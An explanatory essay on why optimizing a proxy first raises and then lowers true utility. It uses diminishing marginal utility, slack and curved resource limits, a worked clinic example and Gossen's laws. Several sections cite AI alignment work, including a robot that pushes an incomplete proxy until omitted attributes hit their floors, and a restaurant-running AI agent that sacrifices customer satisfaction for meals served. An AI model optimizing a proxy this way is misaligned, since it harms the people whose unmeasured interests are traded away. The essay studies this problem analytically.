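# Why pushing a proxy first raises and then lowers true utility when marginal utility diminishes

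## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A proxy is a simplified target that stands in for something harder to measure. Schools track test scores as a proxy for education, for example, and governments track GDP as a proxy for welfare. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth collects such cases and asks when pursuing the proxy does harm. Often it does good at first and harm later. People usually treat this pattern as an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One of several explanations for the pattern requires only that the proxy leaves out something valuable, that resources are limited, and that the more people have of a good thing, the less a bit more of it is worth. It doesn't require cheating or measurement error.

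The manager of a small clinic wants patients to do well and starts paying a bonus for appointments. The nurses have been splitting their day between appointments and phone calls to patients who recently went home. The calls earn no bonus, so the nurses move time from calls to appointments. At first this helps, because people who badly need to see a nurse are queuing, and the dropped calls are to patients who were recovering fine anyway. Once the queue has gone, the bonus still encourages the nurses to move more time. The extra appointments now go to people with little wrong with them, and the dropped calls are to patients with infected wounds. Each hour moved still raises the appointment count, but it now damages patients' health instead of improving it.

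Even the last extra appointment does someone a little good, but less than the phone call it replaced. This happens even though everyone is honest and every appointment is real.

### Attributes, proxies and the resource limit

An *attribute* is one measurable aspect of the world that people value, such as the number of appointments, the number of follow-up calls, a person's income or the diversity of a news feed's content. *True utility* is a function that assigns each state of the world a value for how good it is, based on all its valued attributes. The function can represent moral, aesthetic or prudential value, and nobody has to be able to write it down.

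The *proxy*, in the narrower sense that matters from here on, is the objective that somebody actually optimizes, and it depends on only some of the attributes. An *omitted attribute* is one that true utility counts and the proxy leaves out, like the phone calls. (Proxies can go wrong in other ways. Neth mentions a proxy with the right attributes and the wrong weights, and a proxy that tracks something nobody values in itself, because it usually goes along with something people do value. The clinic's trouble is plain omission.)

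*Slack* is unused resources that let one attribute rise without lowering another. If the nurses were idle between noon and one, they could see patients in that hour without dropping any phone calls. When the slack has run out, the clinic is on the *feasible frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. An early improvement can come from the optimizer using up slack or making good trades on the frontier. The clinic's early gains came from good trades, since the nurses had no idle hours and shortening the queue was worth more than the calls they dropped.

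*Marginal utility* is the extra true utility from one more small unit of an attribute while the others stay fixed. True utility is *linear* in an attribute if marginal utility is the same at every level. For example, a charity that buys one vaccination for every ten dollars does as much good with its thousandth ten dollars as with its first, as long as there are still children to vaccinate. True utility is *strictly concave* in an attribute if each further unit adds less than the one before. Formally, the utility halfway between any two amounts of the attribute is higher than the average of the utilities at those two amounts. If utility is the square root of the attribute, the first unit of utility takes 1 unit of the attribute, the second takes 3 more, and the third takes 5 more.

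A thing with diminishing marginal utility is still worth having more of. Alfred Marshall's law in *Principles of Economics* is that the total benefit rises with every increase in a person's stock, but not as fast as the stock does. Diminishing marginal utility in appointments can therefore slow the clinic's gains but can never by itself reverse them. The reversal has to come from what the nurses give up. By the same law, each successive unit of an attribute they lose lowers utility by more than the last.

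Utility has no natural unit. Decision theorists normally treat a utility function as fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that one may multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. These changes keep a straight line straight and a concave curve concave, so they don't affect whether marginal utility diminishes. If true utility rises and then falls along some path, the peak stays in the same place under any rescaling, even a nonlinear one, that preserves the order of better and worse states.

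### Gossen's two laws

Daniel Bernoulli, Jeremy Bentham and several others had suggested that extra units of a good bring less and less satisfaction before Hermann Heinrich Gossen built a whole economic theory on it in 1854. Gossen had quit the Prussian civil service some years earlier, and he published the book largely at his own expense. Hardly anyone noticed. According to HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*, he ordered the destruction of all the copies just before he died in 1858. Twenty years later a Manchester professor, Robert Adamson, found one in a German bookseller's catalogue and described it to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who had published much the same theory himself and believed it was new. Jevons, in the 1879 preface to *The Theory of Political Economy*, conceded that Gossen had "completely anticipated me". (The same preface digs up a remark by Malthus,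 that many questions in morals and politics resemble problems in which there is "always a point where a certain effect is the greatest", with less of it on either side.)

Economists now call diminishing marginal utility Gossen's First Law. Tubaro (2014) points out in *A Tale of Two Destinies* that Gossen's own version was about time: if a person continues one enjoyment without a break, the enjoyment shrinks until the person has had enough. Gossen derived the familiar version, about quantities of goods, from that one. For simplicity, he usually drew marginal utility as a straight falling line, and Jevons thought the many pages of results Gossen got this way were wasted ingenuity. But the law only requires marginal utility to fall, whatever the shape of the curve.

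The Second Law describes how best to divide a limited budget, which for Gossen was again time. A person who can't pursue every pleasure to satiety gets the most out of the day by stopping each one when all of them have fallen to the same intensity. If instead the last quarter of an hour of reading gives less pleasure than another quarter of an hour of walking would, moving that time to walking raises the total. Each swap makes the next bit of walking worth less and the last remaining bit of reading worth more, so further swaps keep raising the total until the two are equal.

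Once goods have prices, the comparison has to be per unit of money, and the condition for any two goods i and j becomes

MUᵢ / pᵢ = MUⱼ / pⱼ

where MU is marginal utility and p is price. A good that costs twice as much must yield twice as much at the margin to deserve its place.

Tubaro writes about the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who wrote the long introduction to the English edition of Gossen. Georgescu-Roegen disliked the labels "First Law" and "Second Law" because they hide the fact that the First is a postulate and the Second is a theorem. The First Law could turn out to be false for some attribute. The theorem also depends on the postulate, because if marginal utility *rose* with quantity, the split of the budget that makes the ratios equal could be the worst one instead of the best.

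Even Paul Samuelson misapplied the Second Law. In a 1974 draft, he assumed that the marginal utility of salt was constant and concluded that a consumer would spend an entire income on it. Georgescu-Roegen replied that the consumer might buy no salt at all, because the choice depends on relative prices. If other goods start out with more marginal utility per dollar than salt, the consumer buys them until their ratios fall to salt's level, and may run out of money before that happens. Samuelson's published version omits the conclusion about salt.

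Gossen's person considers every pleasure when dividing the day, but someone who optimizes a proxy gives no weight to the attributes it omits. The proxy therefore doesn't show where the ratios are equal, which is where true utility peaks, and optimization continues past that point.

### A human, a robot and one shared limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this situation formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a "human" stands for any designer and a "robot" for any AI agent. The human cares about L attributes and wants more of each, but can change the world only through the robot. Because the human cannot list or measure all the attributes, the robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L.

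All L attributes draw on the same resources. The model represents this with a cost function C(s) of the state s, which increases with every attribute and must not exceed zero. C can be read as resources used minus resources available. When C(s) is below zero, some resources are unused, and when it equals zero, all are in use and the world is on the frontier. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

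From some starting state, the robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and in the long run it pushes the proxy as high as it will go. The model assumes almost nothing else about the robot. The omitted attributes fall because they tie up resources that the proxy attributes could use, not because the robot aims to lower them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this process eventually leaves the human arbitrarily badly off.

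A robot that only has to raise the proxy, however, might cut an omitted attribute sharply for a tiny gain, in which case true utility falls from the first step. For part of their analysis, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, one that puts everything it frees from omitted attributes into the proxy attributes. The same assumption holds in the clinic story, where the nurses spent the time they took from phone calls on appointments rather than on longer breaks.

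Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worked example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the unweighted sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The system begins with a chronological or random feed, so diversity and well-being start high. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, since diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. They also tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and true utility ended below its starting value each time.

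True utility in that example is linear, so its marginal utility doesn't diminish. The curve bends because the squares in the resource limit make each further unit of an attribute use more resources than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell account for both falling marginal utility and rising marginal resource cost with one quantity they call *sensitivity*, which is an attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal resource cost, or (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). This is the ratio from Gossen's Second Law, with resource cost in place of price.

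### Imperfection, shortfall and decline

Critics of proxies tend to make three claims together: that the proxy is imperfect (imperfection), that optimizing it does worse than optimizing true utility would (shortfall), and that optimizing it further lowers true utility (decline). Only imperfection is true by definition, and Neth's small examples help separate the three.

Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, neither of which can go below zero. True utility is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y alone. The proxy is imperfect because it ignores x. But maximizing it leads to x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximizes true utility within the resource limit, because a unit of resource always adds more utility in y than in x.

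Neth's condition for a shortfall, *Minimal Balance*, is that every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. An optimizer that reaches the proxy's maximum has driven all the omitted attributes down to their floors, so under Minimal Balance it falls short of maximum true utility. Neth calls this shortfall the *ideal proxy loss*. The proxy is still the better choice for a manager if measuring everything costs more than this loss. The size of the loss also doesn't show whether true utility was rising or falling on the way to the proxy's maximum.

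That depends on the starting point, as another of Neth's examples shows. Let x be happiness and y beauty, both at least zero, and let true utility be x + y. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of about 6.64. The proxy's maximum is at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, wherever the process begins. If the optimizer uses up all the slack before it reduces beauty, true utility changes as follows.

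| Starting x and y | True utility at the start | Highest value on the way | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |

The shortfall is about 2.4 in every row. With a start from nothing, true utility rises the whole way because there is no beauty to take away. With a start from 2 and 2, it rises to 6, then falls by 1.75, and still finishes slightly above where it began. Somebody who compared only the start and the end would call this a success and miss that stopping earlier would have been much better. Only the start from 3 and 3 leaves the world worse off than no optimization would have, and guaranteeing that outcome takes stronger conditions than guaranteeing a decline.

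Utility is linear in this example too, and the bend is again in the resource limit. Diminishing marginal utility can also cause the drop between the last two columns.

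## How diminishing marginal utility produces a peak

In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, utility is linear and the resource limit is curved. To isolate the effect of diminishing marginal utility, we need a straight limit and curved utility. Suppose the clinic's nurses have ten hours a day between them, and each hour they take from phone calls becomes an hour of appointments. The bonus rewards only appointments, so hours of appointments, x, are the proxied attribute and hours of calls, y, are the omitted one.

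### True utility along the budget line

Let B be the budget, here ten hours, so that x + y = B. The equals sign means that the nurses have no slack and waste nothing. Let u(x) be the utility of the appointments and v(y) the utility of the calls, and let true utility be their sum, U = u(x) + v(y). (Adding them assumes that an extra appointment is worth the same however many calls the nurses make, which isn't always so.)

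The calls get whatever time the appointments leave, so y = B − x, and true utility depends on x alone:

F(x) = u(x) + v(B − x)

The bonus moves the clinic along this curve from left to right. The proxy rises whenever x does, so x also measures how far the optimization has gone. If F peaks along the way, the peak is the point where further optimization starts to lower F.

The slope of the curve is

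F′(x) = u′(x) − v′(B − x)

Here u′ is the marginal utility of appointments, and v′ is the marginal utility of calls when B − x hours are left for them. The minus sign is there because each hour added to x is taken from y. Moving a little more time to appointments raises F while F′ is positive and lowers it once F′ is negative. At the turning point F′ is zero, so the two marginal utilities are equal. This is Gossen's Second Law for the case where a unit of either good takes one hour.

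Differentiating again shows how the slope changes:

F″(x) = u″(x) + v″(B − x)

The second term has a plus sign because differentiating B − x gives a minus sign that cancels the one in front of v′. Diminishing marginal utility is usually expressed as u″ and v″ both being negative. Under that assumption, F″ is also negative, so the slope of F falls continuously as x increases.

The two terms represent two changes that happen together as the nurses move time from calls to appointments. Each added appointment brings less benefit than the one before, because the neediest patients have already been seen. Each dropped call is also a greater loss than the previous one, because the nurses dropped the least important calls first.

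Jevons described a working day in much the same way. The more a labourer has earned, the less he gains from a little more pay, and the longer he has worked, the more the work hurts. Past the point where the gain and the pain balance, he has an "ever-increasing motive" to stop. He stops at that point because he both spends the wages and feels the fatigue. A nurse who pursues the clinic's bonus loses nothing when a call is dropped, and so has no reason to stop at the balance point.

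### Why there is at most one peak

If F″ is negative everywhere, F′ falls as x rises, so F′ can cross zero at most once, from positive to negative. F therefore has at most one peak, and once it starts to fall, it keeps falling.

There is also a proof, without derivatives, that only one split of the ten hours gives the highest true utility. Suppose two different splits tied for the highest. The nurses could also choose the split halfway between them, since it uses ten hours too. Because utility is strictly concave, the halfway split would have higher utility than the two that tied, which contradicts the assumption that they were the highest. This proof also covers strictly concave curves whose second derivative isn't negative everywhere. Osborne points out in *Mathematical methods for economic theory* that a negative second derivative guarantees strict concavity, but the converse is false.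 For example, −x⁴ is strictly concave even though its second derivative is zero at x = 0.

Strict concavity ensures that there is only one best split. If the curve is concave but not strictly concave, it can have a flat top, where a range of splits are equally good.

If true utility is strictly concave, then once it starts to fall, it keeps falling, faster and faster, for as long as the optimization continues. One reliable observation of a fall therefore shows that the peak has passed, and stopping there is always right. Without concavity, true utility could fall and later rise to a new high. Princeton's *Optimization* (2003), a set of lecture notes for an economics course, gives a function that climbs to 2, drops to −0.25, recovers to 0, drops again and finally climbs to 3. Stopping at the first fall would miss the maximum of 3.

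### The clinic in numbers

Let the utility of each attribute be its natural logarithm, so that U = ln x + ln y. Every doubling of an attribute then adds about 0.69 to utility, so going from four hours of calls to eight adds only as much as going from one hour to two. The marginal utility of each attribute is 1 divided by its amount. The clinic starts with two hours of appointments and eight hours of calls.

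| Appointments x (the proxy) | Calls y | Marginal utility of x | Marginal utility of y | Slope F′ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.13 | +0.38 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.14 | +0.19 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.17 | +0.08 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 3.18 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.38 | 2.77 |
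| 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | −0.89 | 2.20 |

At the start, time is worth four times as much in appointments as in calls. True utility climbs from 2.77 to 3.22 at an even split, then falls back to 2.77 when two hours of calls remain and to 2.20 when one hour remains. The proxy rises in every row, with nothing unusual at five hours, so a manager who watches only the appointment count can't tell that true utility has peaked. Scoring the appointments by ln x instead of x wouldn't help, because that score would rise by less each time but just as smoothly before the peak as after it.

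The marginal utilities in the table are rates at a single point, and they change a little over a whole hour. The first hour that the nurses move from calls to appointments adds 0.41 through the appointments and subtracts 0.13 through the calls. The last hour, which raises appointments from eight hours to nine, adds 0.12 and subtracts 0.69.

True utility falls slowly at first. The first hour past the peak lowers it by only 0.04, and the next three lower it by 0.13, 0.27 and 0.58. The slope is zero at the peak, so the loss near the peak grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. A small overshoot therefore does little harm, and it's also hard to notice.

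Early results are also misleading. A forecast that extends the initial rate of improvement in a straight line is always too high, because a concave curve never rises above any of its tangents, as Osborne shows. At the clinic's starting slope of 0.375 per hour, seven more hours of appointments would bring true utility to about 5.4. It actually ends at 2.2, lower than where it started.

Both attributes have diminishing marginal utility in this example, but one would be enough to produce a peak. Suppose an hour of calls were worth 0.2 at every level, which is its marginal utility at the even split, and only the appointments kept their logarithm. The peak would still come at five hours, and going on to nine would cost 0.21. Now suppose that an hour of appointments were always worth 0.2 and only the calls kept their logarithm. The peak would again come at five hours, but going on to nine would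 cost 0.81. The two losses add up to the 1.02 that the clinic loses in the full example, so about four fifths of the fall comes from the growing value of the calls. On the way up it's the other way round. Of the total gain of 0.45, the appointments' changing value accounts for 0.32 and the calls' for 0.13. Most of the rise, in other words, comes from how short of appointments the clinic was, and most of the fall from how few calls remain. (With constant marginal utility in both attributes, a straight budget line produces no peak between its ends.)

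### The break-even point

A horizontal line can cross a strictly concave curve at most twice. So true utility can return to its starting value at most once, and the point where it does is the *break-even point*. For the clinic, this point comes at eight hours of appointments and two hours of calls.

A graph of the two marginal utilities against x shows both the turning point and the break-even point. As x increases, the marginal utility of appointments falls and that of calls rises, and the lines cross at the turning point, five hours. The area between the lines from the start to the crossing is the clinic's total gain, 0.45. The area between them to the right of the crossing is the loss since the turning point, and the clinic breaks even when that area also reaches 0.45. The turning point is exactly halfway between the start and the break-even point here only because the two attributes have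 the same utility function.

Between the turning point and the break-even point, each further step does harm even though the clinic is still better off than at the start. True utility is 0.27 above its starting value with either three or seven hours of appointments, so an inspector who compared the clinic before and after the bonus would reach the same verdict in both cases. Yet at three hours the nurses should move two more hours to appointments, while at seven they should move two hours back. At the break-even point, the inspector would find no effect, even though the nurses have moved six of their ten hours.

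Some processes stop before that point. If a regulation required at least three hours of calls a day, the clinic would end at seven hours of appointments, with true utility past its peak but still above its starting level.

### Three possible shapes

Whether the clinic's true utility rises and then falls depends on where the process starts and ends. The process ends when the omitted attribute reaches its floor. If F is smooth and strictly concave, the signs of F′ at the start and end determine whether the curve only rises, only falls, or rises and then falls.

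F′ is positive at the start and negative at the end, so F rises at first and later falls, and F′ crosses zero somewhere between. The proxied attribute must be worth more at the margin than the omitted one at the start, and less at the end.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of the first half of this condition for any number of attributes. They suppose that the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the starting state, and that it values them as true utility does when the omitted attributes are held at their starting levels. An efficient robot that raises this proxy then also raises true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its starting state. This is because the gain from swapping a less sensitive attribute for a more sensitive one grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the correction for curvature grows with the square of the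 distance, so the gain is larger for short moves. In the clinic, an hour of any activity uses one hour of the nurses' time, so sensitivity equals marginal utility. Appointments start with the higher marginal utility, 0.50 compared with 0.13.

True utility falls from the first step when F′ is zero or negative at the start, because the best split is then either the starting one or lies in the opposite direction from the push. Had the clinic begun with six hours of appointments and four of calls, with everything else unchanged, the bonus would have steadily lowered true utility from 3.18 to 2.20. From that starting split, a bonus for phone calls would have done some good.

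When there is slack, true utility can rise before such a fall. Suppose the nurses begin with six hours of appointments, two of calls and two of idleness. They fill the idle hours with appointments first, and true utility rises from 2.48 to 2.77. But the clinic then has only two hours of calls, far fewer than in the best split, so true utility starts to fall as soon as the idle time is gone. The slope jumps from +0.13 to −0.38 without passing through zero. Princeton covers such kinked peaks, where the curve must rise up to the point and fall after it, but the slope there doesn't have to be zero. The two marginal utilities therefore needn't be equal at the peak, and the gains don't shrink to zero beforehand as a warning.

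If F′ is zero or positive at the end, it was positive all the way there, so true utility rises with the proxy until there is nothing left to take.

Strict concavity rules out a fourth combination of signs, in which the slope is zero or negative at the start and zero or positive at the end. The slope would have to stay level or rise, but strict concavity requires it to fall.

Telling these shapes apart takes less knowledge than finding the peak. It requires knowing only which attribute is worth more at the margin at the start and at the end, without measuring total utility. People can observe the conditions at the start. The comparison at the end is harder because it requires estimating how much the last few calls would be worth in a clinic that has given up nearly all of them, and perhaps nobody has ever seen such a clinic.

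### A curve that never turns

For an example of the third shape, take the same ten hours and the same start, but let true utility be

U = 12 ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y)

Both attributes still have strictly diminishing marginal utility. For appointments it is 12/(1 + x), and for calls it is 1/(1 + y).

| Appointments x | Calls y | Marginal utility of x | Marginal utility of y | Slope F′ | True utility |
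|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.00 | 0.11 | +3.89 | 15.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.17 | +1.83 | 23.29 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | +1.00 | 27.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | +0.70 | 28.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.00 | +0.09 | 28.77 |

The marginal utility of appointments falls throughout, by almost three quarters in total, while that of calls rises ninefold, from 1/9 to 1. The gap between them narrows from 3.89 to 0.09, but calls reach their floor before it closes. Strict concavity therefore guarantees that the gains keep shrinking and that there is at most one peak, but it doesn't guarantee that true utility will turn down. For that to happen, the marginal utility of the omitted attribute must also exceed that of the proxied one before the omitted attribute reaches its floor.

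The formula does have a peak if we extend it past the end of the table. The two marginal utilities are equal there, at about 10.08 hours of appointments and −0.08 hours of calls. The same problem appears in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, where a consumer's ideal bundle contains a negative quantity of one good. The consumer can't buy less than none of it, so the best choice is to buy none, which economists call a corner solution.

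In this example, dropping every phone call is the best use of the nurses' ten hours, and a bonus that ignores calls leads them to do that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow for this, noting that a final state with every omitted attribute at its minimum "may not even be suboptimal".

An attribute can fall to its minimum even when the objective includes it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that runs a restaurant and whose objective counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The paper proves that, when the feasible states are bounded, every point on the frontier is optimal for some objective that rises with every attribute. At one of those points, the agent gives up customer satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. An objective that counts both attributes can still trade one for the other at a rate the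 owners would never accept.

Whether the clinic's curve turns also depends on the 1 inside each logarithm. It gives the last moment of phone calls a finite marginal utility of 1, so a large enough weight on appointments can drive phone time to zero. With ten hours, any weight of 11 or more is enough. In her macroeconomics lecture notes, the economist Andrea Waddle tests for this by setting the quantity to zero in the formula for marginal utility and checking whether the result is infinite. It is finite for ln(1 + y) but infinite for ln y, because 1/y grows without limit as y shrinks to zero.

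If U were 12 ln x + ln y instead, the clinic would therefore have a turning point, at about 9.2 hours of appointments and 0.8 hours of calls. Raising the weight from 12 to 1,000 would move the turning point closer to the end but wouldn't remove it. Whether there is a turning point thus depends largely on how utility behaves when an attribute is nearly gone. The plain logarithm suits attributes people can't do without, such as drinking water. For follow-up calls, a finite utility at zero is easier to believe, because a patient with an infected wound can still come in or ring for an ambulance.

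Even infinite marginal utility at zero matters only if the process can get close to zero. Suppose true utility is 12 ln x + ln y, where x is hours of appointments and y is hours of calls, and a regulation requires at least one hour of calls a day. The nurses then stop at nine hours of appointments. The marginal utility of appointments there is 1.33 and that of calls is 1, so true utility has risen the whole way.

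## Linear utility, and how a peak can appear without diminishing marginal utility

Suppose now that every hour of appointments does patients the same amount of good, however many hours of them the clinic already provides, and that the same goes for phone calls. Let a be the value of an hour of appointments and b the value of an hour of calls, so that U = ax + by. The nurses still have B hours between them and no idle time, so true utility along the budget line is

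F(x) = ax + b(B − x) = bB + (a − b)x

This is a straight line with slope a − b. Each hour that the nurses move from calls to appointments changes true utility by exactly as much as the hour before it. The bonus for appointments therefore helps all the way or hurts all the way, and there is no turning point. (If a equals b, the bonus makes no difference to true utility.)

| Appointments x (the proxy) | Calls y | U = 2x + y | U = x + 2y |
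|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

True utility rises from 12 to 20 if appointments are worth twice as much as calls, but falls from 18 to 10 if calls are worth twice as much as appointments.

A manager of a linear clinic could use a small trial to decide whether to move the nurses' hours. If moving one hour helped patients, the nurses could safely move the rest. In the logarithmic clinic, the manager would be right to move a second hour after the same result, but couldn't tell from it whether to move a seventh.

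### What it costs to leave an attribute out

Under linear utility, when the nurses give up all their calls, the clinic loses b × y₀, the weight of the omitted attribute times its starting amount. Using the freed hours for appointments adds a × y₀, so the net change is (a − b) × y₀. The clinic loses 16 and gains 8 if U = x + 2y, but loses 8 and gains 16 if U = 2x + y.

The loss can therefore never exceed what the calls were worth at the start, and a manager can calculate it from the current value of an hour of calls. In the logarithmic clinic, that calculation underestimates the loss. Cutting calls from eight hours to one lowers utility by 2.08, but multiplying the seven lost hours by the marginal value at eight hours, 0.125, gives only about 0.88. If the nurses give up the last hour as well, the loss is infinite.

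Under linear utility, optimizing a proxy that omits an attribute can also still reach the best feasible state, as in Neth's example where true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. This holds with any number of attributes because the best plan puts every hour into whichever attribute adds the most utility per hour. A proxy made up of that attribute alone leads to the same plan, even if it omits twenty others.

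If the proxy omits the more valuable attribute, true utility ends up below its maximum. With U = x + 2y, the best state is ten hours of calls, worth 20, but the bonus leads to a state worth 10.

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that people with linear preferences would have much less reason to fear a proxy. He imagines a robot that can stand on a left-hand or a right-hand square. One candidate reward function rewards each turn on the left, the other rewards each turn on the right, and the robot considers the left-hand function slightly more probable. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, even though this gets no reward if the right-hand function is correct. Armstrong points out that someone who favoured the right-hand function, but didn't yet know which function would turn out more probable, would also choose this policy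 over walking back and forth, which wastes turns in the middle.

The clinic's table has the same property. If a coin toss decides whether appointments or calls are the activity worth 2, expected true utility is 15 in every row, so the bonus doesn't change it. With logarithms, if true utility is equally likely to be 2 ln x + ln y or ln x + 2 ln y, its expected value rises from 4.16 at the start to 4.83 at the even split, then falls to 3.30 when one hour of calls remains. Similarly, once Armstrong gives both of his robot's reward functions mildly diminishing returns, the robot's best policy is to keep going back to both squares.

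The averaging argument works only if the omitted attribute is equally likely to have the larger or the smaller weight. Armstrong thinks this is unusual in the cases people worry about, where the proxy is too simple and leaves out something crucial. Linear utility limits the harm from such a proxy but doesn't prevent it, as the fall from 18 to 10 shows. Armstrong also doubts that human preferences are linear. He argues that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't equivalent to one that has both, and he suspects that people fear proxies partly because they tacitly know this.

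### Slack

Without diminishing marginal utility, true utility can still rise and then fall if there is slack at the start. Suppose the clinic has twenty nurse hours a day and begins with two hours spent on appointments, ten on calls and eight idle. Let U = x + 2y, so an hour of calls is always worth twice as much as an hour of appointments.

| Appointments x (the proxy) | Calls y | Idle hours | True utility |
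|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 26 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The bonus first fills the idle hours with appointments, and true utility rises by 1 per hour, from 22 to 30. After that, each new hour of appointments replaces an hour of calls, and true utility falls by 1 per hour until it reaches 20. Both marginal utilities stay constant throughout. True utility peaks because added appointments replace idle hours first and calls later.

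Small trials would now mislead the manager, because the first eight would each show the same gain and the ninth would show a loss.

The turning point also depends little on how valuable the calls are. It comes at ten hours of appointments, when the idle time runs out, whether an hour of calls is worth 1.1 or 100. If calls are worth more than appointments, their value determines only how steeply true utility falls afterwards. If they are worth less, true utility keeps rising, but more slowly. With U = 2x + y, for example, it rises from 14 to 30 as the idle hours fill up, and then to 40.

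So even a manager who knew that utility and the limit on hours were both linear, and that the bonus omitted just one attribute, wouldn't know when to withdraw the bonus. If calls are worth more than appointments and there are no idle hours, the clinic should never introduce it. If calls are worth less than appointments, the clinic should never withdraw it. Utility peaks partway only if calls are worth more and there are idle hours, and the manager has to count those hours to find the peak.

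Slack can exist even when no workers are idle. The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that had to meet targets for the number of nails and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If a factory starts with a mould so big that its nails are useless, a smaller mould gives it more nails and better ones. Making more nails then also improves their quality, which the target omits, until the nails are a sensible size.

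The post argues that such easy improvements are usually gone by the time anyone sets a target, because everyone in a business agrees to changes that help one department and harm none. Real organizations should therefore usually start on or near the feasible frontier. A reply to the post makes the opposite point, that a proxy needs slack to look good in the first place, because raising the proxy reliably raises the true objective only while there is slack. Both can be true of the same organization at different times. A clinic might choose its bonus in a year when the nurses had idle hours, see excellent results, and keep paying it in a year when they had none.

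*Constructing Goodhart* also describes a factory that starts on the frontier with too few nails. Pushing for more nails raises utility at first, then lowers it once the factory moves along the frontier past the best point. This requires a curved frontier or a nonlinear utility function, because if the frontier were straight and utility linear, making more nails would either raise utility all the way along the frontier or lower it all the way.

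### Rising costs

The frontier bends if an attribute takes more resources to increase as it grows. Suppose the clinic's consulting room is free for only five hours a day, enough for five one-hour appointments. After that, the nurses have to visit patients at home, and each appointment takes two hours, including the drive. An appointment is always worth 3, and an hour of calls is always worth 2. The nurses have ten hours and no idle time.

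The nurses begin with two appointments and eight hours of calls, for a true utility of 22. Each of the next three appointments replaces one hour of calls and raises true utility by 1, to a peak of 25. From the sixth appointment on, each one replaces two hours of calls and lowers true utility by 1. The nurses run out of calls at seven and a half appointments, when true utility is 22.5. An appointment at the patient's home is worth as much as one in the consulting room, but true utility falls because it takes the place of twice as many hours of calls.

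The peak here sits at a corner where two straight pieces of the frontier meet. (Corners of this kind matter for trained AI systems, because *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric explanation of the rise and fall in a setting where returns are linear.)

If the resource needed for each additional unit rises smoothly instead, the frontier is a curve. Let the limit be x² + y² = 100 and true utility be U = x + y. The first unit of either attribute then uses 1 unit of resource, the second 3, the third 5 and the tenth 19. At the start, x = 2 and y ≈ 9.8, so giving up a little y frees enough resource for almost five times as much x, and true utility rises from 11.8. It peaks at 14.1 when x = y ≈ 7.07, where a small increase in either attribute uses the same amount of resource. Past that point, each gain in x requires a larger loss of y, so true utility falls, reaching 10 when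 the optimizer gets to x = 10 and y = 0.

A comment on *Constructing Goodhart* uses a smaller circle, x² + y² = 2, with x as the proxy and x + y as the true objective. The optimizer starts at the best point, x = y = 1, so increasing x only lowers true utility, from 2 to about 1.41.

Armstrong notes that small errors in an objective do little damage if the frontier is rounded, but can move the outcome from one end to the other if it is flat. For example, let the true utility be x + 1.1y, and compare the straight limit x + y = 10 with the circle x² + y² = 100, which has the same two end points. An optimizer that swaps the weights maximizes 1.1x + y. On the straight limit, it chooses x = 10 and y = 0 instead of x = 0 and y = 10, so true utility is 10 instead of 11. On the circle, it chooses a point close to the best one and loses less than 0.1 out of 14.9.

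Now suppose the optimizer gives y no weight. It ends at x = 10 and y = 0 under either limit, with a true utility of 10. That is 1 less than the best on the straight limit, but 4.9 less than the best on the circle. Rounding the frontier therefore reduces the utility lost to small errors in the weights but increases the loss from omitting an attribute, because the best state on the circle contains a good deal of both attributes.

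### Changing the units

We can turn the example with the circle into one with diminishing marginal utility just by measuring the attributes differently. Let p = x² be the amount of resource that goes into the first attribute and q = y² the amount that goes into the second. Then

p + q = 100 and U = √p + √q

The limit is now straight and utility is strictly concave in each variable, but no fact about the world has changed. The optimizer starts at p = 4 and q = 96, reaches the peak at p = q = 50 and ends at p = 100 and q = 0, with the same true utility at every stage as before.

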